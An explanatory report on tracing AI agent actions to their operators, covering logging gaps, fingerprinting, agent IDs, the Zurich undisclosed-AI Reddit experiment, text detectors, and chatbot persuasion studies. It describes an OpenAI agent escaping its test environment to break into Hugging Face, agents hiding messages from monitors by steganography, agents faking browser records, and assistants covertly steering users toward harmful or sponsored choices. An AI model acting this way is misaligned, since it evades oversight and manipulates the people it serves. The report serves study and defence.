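# AI agent actions that have real effects but leave no attributable trace

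## What records an agent's action leaves and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, browsing the web, and writing or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot that answers one reader's question, an agent can book a flight, file a complaint or post a comment, so its actions can affect people who never chose to deal with it. When such an action does harm, somebody has to establish which agent run, account or organisation caused it. This is called attribution, and it depends on an attributable trace, which is a record that lets someone link the effect to the run, account or operator behind it.

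Three parties matter besides the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and holds the account behind it. The provider is the company that hosts the model the agent runs on and logs the calls to that model; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers. The affected party is whoever feels the effect of the action, such as the owner of a website or the recipient of a message. (Some papers write "vendor" for the provider and "victim" for the affected party.)

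### One web form, four sets of records

Suppose a small business owner tells an agent to complain to a supplier through the contact form on the supplier's website. The agent opens the page, types a name and a message, and submits the form. This can leave records in four places.

| Place | Who holds the record | What it can contain | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | The operator | Instructions, tool calls, the text typed, screenshots | The agent run, and through it the operator |
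| The model service | The provider | Text into and out of the model, time, session | The account that made the model calls |
| The network | Internet, cloud and proxy companies | IP addresses, times, connection details | A subscriber, a data centre or a proxy service |
| The receiving site | The site's owner | The page request, browser details, cookies, the form's contents | Whatever name the agent typed, or a logged-in user |

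The operator's record could be the fullest of these, but it exists only if the operator or the agent's developer set it up. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes open standards for recording what software does, defines a field for the arguments an agent passes to a tool, so a trace in that format can hold the exact wording of the complaint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should also log the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions, and deployers should protect the log against tampering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found detailed action traces in 10 of them. Another 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

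The provider's log is valuable because it has the account, but it does not last. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for text that customers send and receive through its API. Both companies also offer some business customers "zero data retention", under which the provider does not normally store the text, though Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep a session for up to two years if it flags the session for misuse. A supplier who takes six weeks to work out that the complaint came from an agent will therefore usually be too late. The provider's log also covers only the provider's own service. When an operator uses Claude to control a computer through Anthropic's API, for example, the screenshots stay with the operator.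 Despite their name, the "audit logs" that OpenAI offers its business customers cover administrative events such as new users and changed access keys, and contain none of the requests an agent made.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents, along with ordinary browsers and older kinds of bot, to test websites with a three-field form. For each visit they kept the network packets, the web server's access log and a browser fingerprint, which is a set of technical details, such as screen size and number of processor cores, that a script on the page collects. Agents that ran on the user's machine arrived from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Claude browser extension could also inherit the user's cookies, so on a site where the user had already logged in, the agent's and the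 user's clicks would belong to one session. Among the cloud agents, ChatGPT Agent always arrived from the network of Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, whereas the cloud version of Browser Use came from 35 different networks and Skyvern from 34. Both Browser Use and Skyvern advertise residential proxies, services that route traffic through household connections. An investigator who traced a residential proxy address could end up at the home of someone who had no part in the matter.

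Using all the layers together, Fayolle and colleagues' classifier identified the tool behind a visit with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 59.6% using IP data alone. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy in telling six types of agent from one another, from humans and from older crawlers, using request timing, connection details and mouse and keyboard behaviour. Both teams worked on their own sites with a short list of known tools, and Fayolle and colleagues ran all their local tests on two Linux machines, so accuracy is likely to be lower on the open web. An ordinary site would also have to install the scripts first. The bigger limitation is that the classifiers identify the tool but not who is using it, so the supplier in the example could learn that Skyvern filled in the form but not whose Skyvern it was.

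An agent could identify itself to the websites it visits, but Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied do so by default. Seven publish stable IP ranges and user-agent strings (the line of text in which a browser gives its name and version), which a site can check. Six use Chrome-like strings and home or local IP addresses, which make their traffic look human. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but does not identify the customer who set the task. Companies disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves or follow sites' rules for crawlers. Perplexity, an AI search company, argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, and may therefore ignore the file that tells crawlers what to avoid. Amazon has threatened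 legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, does not identify itself.

### The provider and the affected party each hold half

Together, the four sets of records can document the complaint completely, but different parties hold them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the observability gap. The affected party can observe the agent's behaviour and traffic but has no access to the model calls or the account behind them. The provider has both but cannot observe the outside events that prompted the calls, so neither party can link the action to an account on its own.

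To have a provider search for the text of the complaint, the supplier first has to guess which provider to ask. That provider then has to find one session among all those that were running at the time, and the operator's own software may have altered the text on its way to or from the model. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive signal, called a canary, in content the agent will read, so that the provider has something easier to find.

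Their example of the gap is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic whom to contact, so the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. Both are technology companies with staff to investigate, and a supplier with a contact form would be far less able to trace an agent's action.

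The gap is wider for some agents than for others. An operator holds the account and can also log the tool calls, so an honest operator with a decent log could answer the supplier's question by checking it. Chocron and colleagues assume the operator won't help, which is sensible if the operator is a fraudster but rather pessimistic if it is an ordinary business. A provider that runs the whole agent is in a similar position to the operator. OpenAI, for example, hosts the virtual browser that ChatGPT Agent uses, so it handles the web requests as well as the model calls. When operators run a downloadable model on their own hardware, there is no provider log, and the method of Chocron and colleagues does not apply.

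### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Many of the terms used to describe ways of closing these gaps come from two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs that shows others they are dealing with an agent. It could be a line in the header of a web request or a watermark on an image. Somebody has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can read it, and whether it identifies the specific agent or only shows that an agent was involved. The label can also point to an "agent card" with details such as the user, the developer and the tools the agent may use.

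Real-time monitoring means that software checks an agent's inputs and outputs as they pass and flags or blocks some of them. It doesn't have to store anything, so a provider can promise a customer not to keep logs and still watch for abuse. But it catches only problems that can be recognised immediately, such as a leak of sensitive data or a breach of a usage cap. Activity logs are stored records of inputs and outputs, which can be examined when harm becomes apparent later. The company that runs the agent can keep them, and so can the owner of any tool or website the agent uses. How much detail to keep, and for how long, has to be weighed against privacy, because if agents come to handle much of a person's business, their logs will record much of what that person does.

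All three measures depend on companies that run agents or models for others, because those companies already handle the inputs and outputs. Chan acknowledges in a summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* that users who run agents themselves would have to implement the measures, and that some will not bother. In that case, a bank or other service could require a digital signature before dealing with an agent.

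Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, develop the identifier into an agent ID, which is unique to one instance of an agent, meaning the model together with a particular user's tools, memory and history. Others can attach information to it, such as a certificate or the legal identity of the person responsible. Existing substitutes have gaps. A login token works with a single service, so it cannot link one agent's actions across several sites or link a helper agent to the agent that started it. IP addresses change, and people share them. A forum account may lead only to a pseudonym.

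An agent ID doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Anyone can read a car's number plate, but a registry holds the owner's details. A trusted intermediary could do the same for agents and release a name when there is good reason. But an ID is useful only where other parties recognise it. It also needs cryptography to prevent forgery, and someone could still steal it.

Each of these measures applies to something that passes through a channel somebody controls. Identifiers and agent IDs attach to outputs and requests, while monitoring and logs cover inputs, outputs and tool calls. These measures work well for the web form, where pressing the button sends a request that can carry a label and that several parties can log, but much less well for other ways an agent can have an effect.

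An agent's message to a person can carry a disclosure, and the provider may have a full record of it. But no system logs the message's effect, which is a change in what the person believes. A real-time monitor also has little evidence to act on, because a persuasive paragraph need not break any clear rule. If someone copies the text into a forum under an invented name, the copy loses any label stored in the metadata.

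A label on an agent's outputs does not cover what the agent reads. Opening a file may produce a request that the file store can log, but if the agent uses its user's permissions, the log entry can look like the user's own routine access. When the agent draws a conclusion by combining documents it has already read, it makes no further request that anyone could log.

An agent can also get something done by asking a person to do it. The person makes the phone call or signs the letter, and the affected party's record then correctly identifies that person. Chan and colleagues think it is likely infeasible to link even mouse clicks to agents, and ask whether linking groups of actions would be better. A phone call that a person makes at an agent's suggestion is harder to link to the agent than a mouse click.

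Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not know a message was sent. If two agents communicate this way, the log may be complete and contain the hidden message, but a monitor that checks the visible text for forbidden content will pass it.

### Four ways a trace fails

"It left no trace" can therefore describe several different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

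Sometimes nobody keeps a record, because the operator ran the agent without logging, the customer had a zero-retention agreement, or the agent drew a conclusion from what it had already read. A later investigation can't recover text that nobody kept, so the only remedy is to decide beforehand to keep it.

A record can also lack an identity. The supplier's copy of the complaint includes a time, an address and a browser version, but none of them leads to the operator. Collecting more data of this kind identifies the software more precisely, as the fingerprinting studies show, but does not help identify the operator. Agent IDs and identity binding are meant to supply the missing link to an account.

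A good record may also sit where nobody looks. The provider may hold both the complaint and the account that produced it for up to 30 days, yet have no reason to connect them with a puzzled supplier. Chan argues that information does not reduce risk unless someone has a process for acting on it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes observability, which lets an operator know that something happened, from auditability, which requires a record good enough to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. An operator can have plenty of observability and very little auditability. The problem gets harder when agents from several organisations take part, because somebody has to keep the separate logs coherent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives that job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

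Finally, the record can be false. Fayolle and colleagues found that the web agent Crawl4AI sent an old default version number in place of its real one and, in its stealth mode, invented a referring page. Staufer and colleagues report that Cloudflare has documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers using generic signatures to get around blocks. Records can also be false by accident. On some of the test sites, Cloudflare's protection stood between visitor and server, and for the simplest bots the server logged Cloudflare's address instead of the bot's. A false record is arguably worse than none, since an investigator may accept it and stop looking. Investigators can detect false records by comparing them with an independent source, as Fayolle and colleagues did when they checked the altered version number against the one reported by the browser's scripting interface. Tamper-evident logs and signed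 requests also help, provided that the log was accurate when written.

Several of these failures can affect the same action. The supplier's complaint might have no runtime log and an entry on the site with no name on it, while a provider holds a complete record that nobody thinks to request.

### The objection that people leave the same gaps

Chocron and colleagues write that "Agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans". Agents use the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same metadata. A person can also hide their identity, for example by filling in a supplier's contact form under a false name from a café. In 2024 Chan and colleagues suggested that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because a central company handles what goes in and out. That seems right for agents on hosted models, since the company keeps a month of records on how the agent composed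 each message, and no company keeps such records on a human fraudster.

The case for a difference rests on speed, numbers, and harm that no operator intended. The argument about speed and numbers is that investigators can't keep up. They can already follow platform records, payments and court orders from an offence to the person responsible, but each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. Meanwhile, one operator can run many agents at once, and each of those can start others. As evidence, Chocron and colleagues offer a comparison with software vulnerabilities. Reports of these rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog kept growing. This is a reasonable analogy for how rising volume affects manual review, but it doesn't count agent incidents that nobody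 could trace. It therefore supports a forecast that investigators will fall behind more than a finding that they already have.

Agents can also cause harm that their operators didn't intend. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. They also imagine a misconfigured price-checking agent that swamps someone else's service with requests. Either operator might be unaware of the harm. An employee who exceeds instructions remembers doing so, and a manager can ask about it. But after an agent's run ends, there may be nobody who knows what happened, and an investigator has only the logs that somebody chose to keep.

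## The Zurich experiment with undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion forums, to see whether the comments could change people's minds. They did not disclose that AI had written them. The comments appeared in r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" (∆) to a reply that shifts their opinion. A change of belief normally leaves no record, but here the poster publicly credits the comment responsible. The credit goes to an account under an invented name that does not reveal who or what runs it.

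### How the experiment worked

The anonymous draft report *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. A language model screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the models that wrote the comments might lack information about them. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing topic and reading difficulty across the conditions.

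In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, another model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which the writing models could use. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-styled condition used a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that earned deltas. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best one, and one of the team's accounts posted it. The team wrote none of the comments, but a researcher checked each one for harmful content.

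Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the comments that the forum's moderators later released. In about 43% of them, the supposed author claimed a personal or professional identity.

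Counts of the comments differ. The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the team wrote it while the experiment was still running. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers told users that they had tried to launch 34 accounts, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). Within two weeks, 21 of these had been shadow-banned, while the other 13 carried on. A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but no one else can see its posts.

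### Were the AI comments more persuasive than people?

| Author of the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-styled | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. But they randomised posts only among the three AI conditions, so the human figure comes from whoever chose to reply. It covers top-level comments, which must challenge the poster's view under the forum's rules, and counts a delta awarded anywhere in the discussion below. Counting deltas this way favours the human commenters, but the figure still includes hurried and half-hearted replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts.

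In their draft, the researchers partly answer this objection by comparing the AI conditions with individual users. Among people who had posted at least 30 comments and earned at least 30 deltas, the personalised AI's rate would have placed it in the 98th percentile. The researchers also report that the advantage remained when they allowed for how quickly the AI replied. Lazy human commenters probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of those commenters may also have used AI, as The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out, in which case the baseline wasn't entirely human.

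A bigger problem is that the team discarded all posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. They do not say whether they filtered the human baseline the same way. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. The Decoder reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of just under 8%, which is about half the rate in the two best conditions. However, the comment total probably includes comments on deleted posts, where a delta was less likely.

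The results also give little evidence that personal information helped. The personalised and generic rates are almost identical, and their intervals overlap nearly completely. The community-styled comments did worse, but they came from a different model, so their style may not be the reason.

Users of r/changemyview have also volunteered to have their views challenged, and a delta may mean only that a poster found one point worth considering. Nobody checked whether posters still held the new view a week later. By contrast, when people know they are talking to a chatbot, researchers can study its persuasiveness with consenting participants and follow-up surveys. Others cannot now check the delta rates properly because the team withdrew the paper and stopped using its dataset, and the public archive does not show which model or condition produced each comment.

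### The researchers gave themselves away

The forum learned of the experiment because the researchers disclosed it. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators argued with the team for more than a month, then told users on 26 April, roughly five to six months after the first comments. According to the draft, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it without saying so, but nobody traced the comments to Zurich.

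A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live, in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that the company had identified most of the researchers' accounts before the disclosure, which fits the 21 shadow-bans. Yet Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that neither the moderators nor the company had known about the experiment beforehand. So Reddit could recognise many of the accounts as inauthentic without discovering who ran them or why. An operator with worse intentions would have had no reason to write to the moderators, and the 13 remaining accounts could have stopped posting without anyone learning what they were.

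The records were scattered, as they would have been for the complaint to the supplier. The comments were public, Reddit held the account data, and the researchers held the drafts and the inferred profiles. Any company hosting the models could have logged the calls, including the instructions to profile Reddit users. But if those logs were kept for 30 days, the ones from November were gone well before the moderators heard from Zurich. A monitor at the provider could have flagged the profiling as it happened, but it would have had to see past a false claim of consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers told the model in their prompt that the users had given informed consent.

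That false statement was one of several ethical objections. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked, and complained that the team had added personalisation without a new ethics review. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers replied that the experiment could show how people respond to real bad actors only if users were unaware, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. According to the moderators' account in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. The team later apologised and decided not to publish. The university has declined to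 name the researchers or their department, so the public can trace the comments only to the university.

### What Reddit could learn from the accounts

The early bans are the best evidence that account monitoring can work. They caught 21 of the 34 false accounts (62%) before those accounts had spent months arguing with people. But judging the filter also requires knowing how often it hides genuine newcomers. If it hides thousands of them, it is a poor filter even with this catch rate. The bans also don't show that Reddit recognised AI writing, since filters often react to signs of spam that a human could equally well produce.

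*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) reports an experiment on YouTube in which an account that openly described itself as an AI agent posted fact-checking comments. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they contained links or because the account said it was a bot. A filter that removes comments for disclosing a bot can penalise an honest AI account while missing an undisclosed one.

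Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit said it had improved its automated detection after the disclosure, and that by May 2025 it was also stepping up efforts to verify that users are human. Verification would make it harder for an agent to open accounts on its own. It would have done less to stop the Zurich team, because real people launched the accounts and reviewed every comment, and any of them could have passed a check. Limiting how many accounts one verified person can hold would have hindered the team more, but it would also have somewhat reduced the anonymity that lets people discuss subjects such as sexual assault on Reddit.

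### Coordination without copied text

Platforms also look for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike. An older botnet is fairly easy to spot this way, because its accounts may post the same text or act at the same moment. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that language models make this method less effective, since each account can pursue the same goal in different words. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

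The Zurich accounts do not meet that definition. They shared a goal and a pipeline, but a person checked each comment, and the draft describes no mechanism by which the accounts learned from one another. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from coordinated synthetic personas and from human-led campaigns that use generative AI, and the experiment falls somewhere between the latter two. Its accounts were therefore simpler than those described in warnings about swarms, but 13 of them still lasted until the end.

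A search for coordination might have struggled partly because the accounts hardly ever met in the same discussion. The 1,532 comments in Jaidka and Ahmed's archive appear in 1,515 threads, so a detector that looks for accounts backing each other up would have found almost nothing. Reddit could instead have compared connection data and account histories, which outsiders cannot see.

The accounts may also have shared a style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience, whereas earlier studies of human arguments on the forum found no claim to authority in most comments. They call this pattern, along with disagreement in 93% of the AI comments, a signature of the covert agents. However, the forum requires top-level comments to disagree, and the human figures come from other studies rather than from the same threads, which weakens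 the comparison. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that AI personas express themselves very consistently across contexts. Consistency makes a persona convincing, but it could also help a platform recognise the persona. Neither paper reports how often detection based on these patterns would wrongly flag people on a live forum.

### Detecting AI-written comments

Text detectors can work on a single comment, without any account data. One common type measures how predictable the words are to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human text. Researchers often measure a detector's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

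Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They took 300 Reddit posts written before ChatGPT existed, had four language models write matching posts and replies, and ran detectors on the results. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, did well on full posts, with an AUROC between 0.875 and 0.966 depending on the model. On comments, it reached 0.794 for GPT-4o but only 0.552 to 0.664 for the other three models, the low end of which is close to chance (0.5).

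A second detector, Binoculars, compares the responses of two language models and works better on short text. Its AUROC on comments was 0.939 for GPT-4o, 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.768 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.698 for GLM-5.2, a 2026 model that the researchers included as a hard case. Detection was least accurate on the newest model, but age doesn't fully explain the differences, because DeepSeek-V3 came out before Claude Sonnet 4 and was harder to detect. A platform cannot assume that a detector tested on one company's model will work on another's, even if the two models are the same age.

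The Zurich comments would have been comparatively easy to detect because their median length was 226 words and many came from GPT-4o. Detection is harder on much of Reddit, where many comments are short. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded comments under 200 characters as too short to score reliably, which ruled out more than half of the comments in the advice forums they studied and nearly three-quarters of those in hobby forums.

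Even a good detector would have struggled with how rare the AI comments were. The researchers put their output at 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that received about 7,000. The base rate, meaning the share of all comments that really were theirs, was therefore about 0.2%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. On a day with 13 Zurich comments it would catch about 12 and raise about 70 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about seven false alarms, and moderators could reasonably check them all. (This treats every other comment as human, which nobody has established.)

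Moderators could do better by judging accounts instead of single comments. The 13 accounts averaged well over 100 comments each, and a detector that is right most of the time should flag far more of a bot's comments than a person's. But this works only if false alarms fall at random, and they may not. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, compared with 1.5% of other posts. The gap is small and the detector dates from the time of GPT-2, but the direction is worrying because someone whose ordinary style resembles a model's could be flagged on comment after comment. Checking more of their writing would then only make the case against them look stronger.

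Newer commercial detectors make fewer mistakes of this kind. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, and found very low false-positive rates for the label "AI". Counting text labelled "mixed" as well made Pangram's rate much higher but GPTZero's only slightly higher. GPTZero's rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. Essays are longer and more formal than most comments, so the low rates may not carry over to Reddit.

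Combining two detectors helps with false alarms more than with missed cases. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found no pre-2022 page that both of its detectors wrongly flagged in the samples they both checked. But the detectors tended to catch the same AI-written pages, so a second detector finds fewer of the pages the first one missed than its accuracy alone would suggest.

Researchers can estimate how much AI text a forum contains without accusing anyone. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) measured machine-written text across Reddit using a high detection threshold, which limits false positives but misses an unknown amount of AI text. Ibrahim and Zaki averaged detector scores over whole communities and compared advice forums with hobby forums, so that constant detector errors cancelled out. They found no extra rise in AI-written comments in the advice forums. This is reassuring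 about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which Binoculars could detect, but it is little evidence about models whose comments both detectors largely missed. An average also can't identify 13 individual accounts, and their dozen or so comments a day could be added to a forum the size of r/changemyview without visibly changing its score.

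## Persuasion in private chatbot conversations

The Reddit users did not know that an AI was writing to them, but the deltas they awarded made some of their changes of mind public. In a private chatbot conversation, the user knows they are talking to an AI, and both the user and the provider may have the full transcript, but nothing in it marks when the user's opinion or product preference changed. Researchers can measure such effects by asking people for their views before and after a conversation and comparing their answers with a control group's, but a provider usually has only the transcript.

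### How far chatbots move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The models had instructions to argue for a set position, and the statements covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

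GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of its persuasive effect remained. By then, the provider might have deleted its log of the conversation.

Training and prompting affected persuasion more than the model's size or its knowledge of the user. Telling the model to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which fits the near-identical results for personalised and generic comments on Reddit.

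The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model without leaving logs with a provider.

Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. The researchers used an AI model to check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the greater persuasiveness, though. When the researchers told one model to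 make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than their accuracy did, so a monitor that checks facts could catch the errors and still miss persuasion that relies on true claims.

Users are unlikely to notice a chatbot's false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Their chatbots beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, but lost this advantage when limited to human message lengths and typing speeds. The chatbots could also change what people did. Participants who could give part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 15p more after talking with an AI than after talking with a professional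 fundraiser.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The lasting effect of a single conversation seems small. The experiments don't show what happens to somebody who talks with the same chatbot every day. Outside a paid study, many people would not spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

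### Assistants with a hidden aim

Unlike a chatbot that openly argues for a policy, an assistant that gives advice can have an aim the user never sees. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested such assistants on 233 participants. Each participant considered invented dilemmas about either money (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or emotions (such as how to handle a conflict with a friend). Every dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

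One group had a neutral assistant. The second group's assistant had a hidden aim, with instructions that awarded it points for steering the user towards a particular harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the financial dilemmas, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases in the second group and 28.3% in the neutral group. (These figures come from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional dilemmas, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%.

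The list of tactics did not increase harmful choices any further. An operator can therefore steer people without listing manipulation tactics in the chatbot's instructions, and a monitor that searches the instructions for known tactics would miss it.

About 86% of participants with the plain hidden-aim assistant still called it helpful. Only 13% in the financial dilemmas and 8% in the emotional ones mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, but the researchers had not asked about one, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The choices were hypothetical, and people may defer to an assistant more readily when their decisions have no real consequences for them.

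In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a more realistic task. They asked 2,012 people to use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book, which they would receive after the study. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

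| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot placed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

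People who noticed no bias count as zero in the accuracy figures, and most people noticed none. Even when the chatbot did not try to hide its persuasion, only 22% reported any bias. Concealment made the chatbot harder to detect but less persuasive. Labels and a warning made the promoted books easier to identify, but the fall in sponsored choices was not statistically significant.

The chatbot tactics most strongly associated with the choice of a sponsored book were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. A reader of one transcript would see an enthusiastic paragraph about one book and a dull sentence about another, and both could be accurate. To recognise the bias, the reader would need the list of sponsored books or many conversations to compare.

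The harm in this experiment was small. About the same share of people in every condition kept their chosen book instead of taking a dollar. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, so sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. An operator that promoted overpriced insurance in the same way could do more harm.

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting them in ChatGPT in January 2026. Neither shows that sponsors secretly shape the answers, but users who suspect this may have a defence. In the paper's experiments, a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, possibly because a table gives every product similar space.

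A separate program could also warn users during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one that reads a chatbot's messages and alerts the user, through an animated dog, when it detects a manipulative tactic. In a trial with 150 people, recognising manipulation and resisting it did not necessarily go together. Fabian Herweg, a co-author of a study of biased AI investment advice, argues in a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release that disclosing the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to monitor and audit the advice.

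### Finding the operator's aim in a transcript

An outside auditor would see the conversation but not the operator's instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an auditor could work out. They had 15 models play a company's customer assistant and, in some runs, told the model to promote an option it would not normally recommend. In one example, a customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant, instructed to promote the voucher, cites the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

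The researchers trained detectors to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's circumstances from ordinary sales talk. The best detector was right 83% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Detection worked about as well when the operator had told the assistant to hide its goal.

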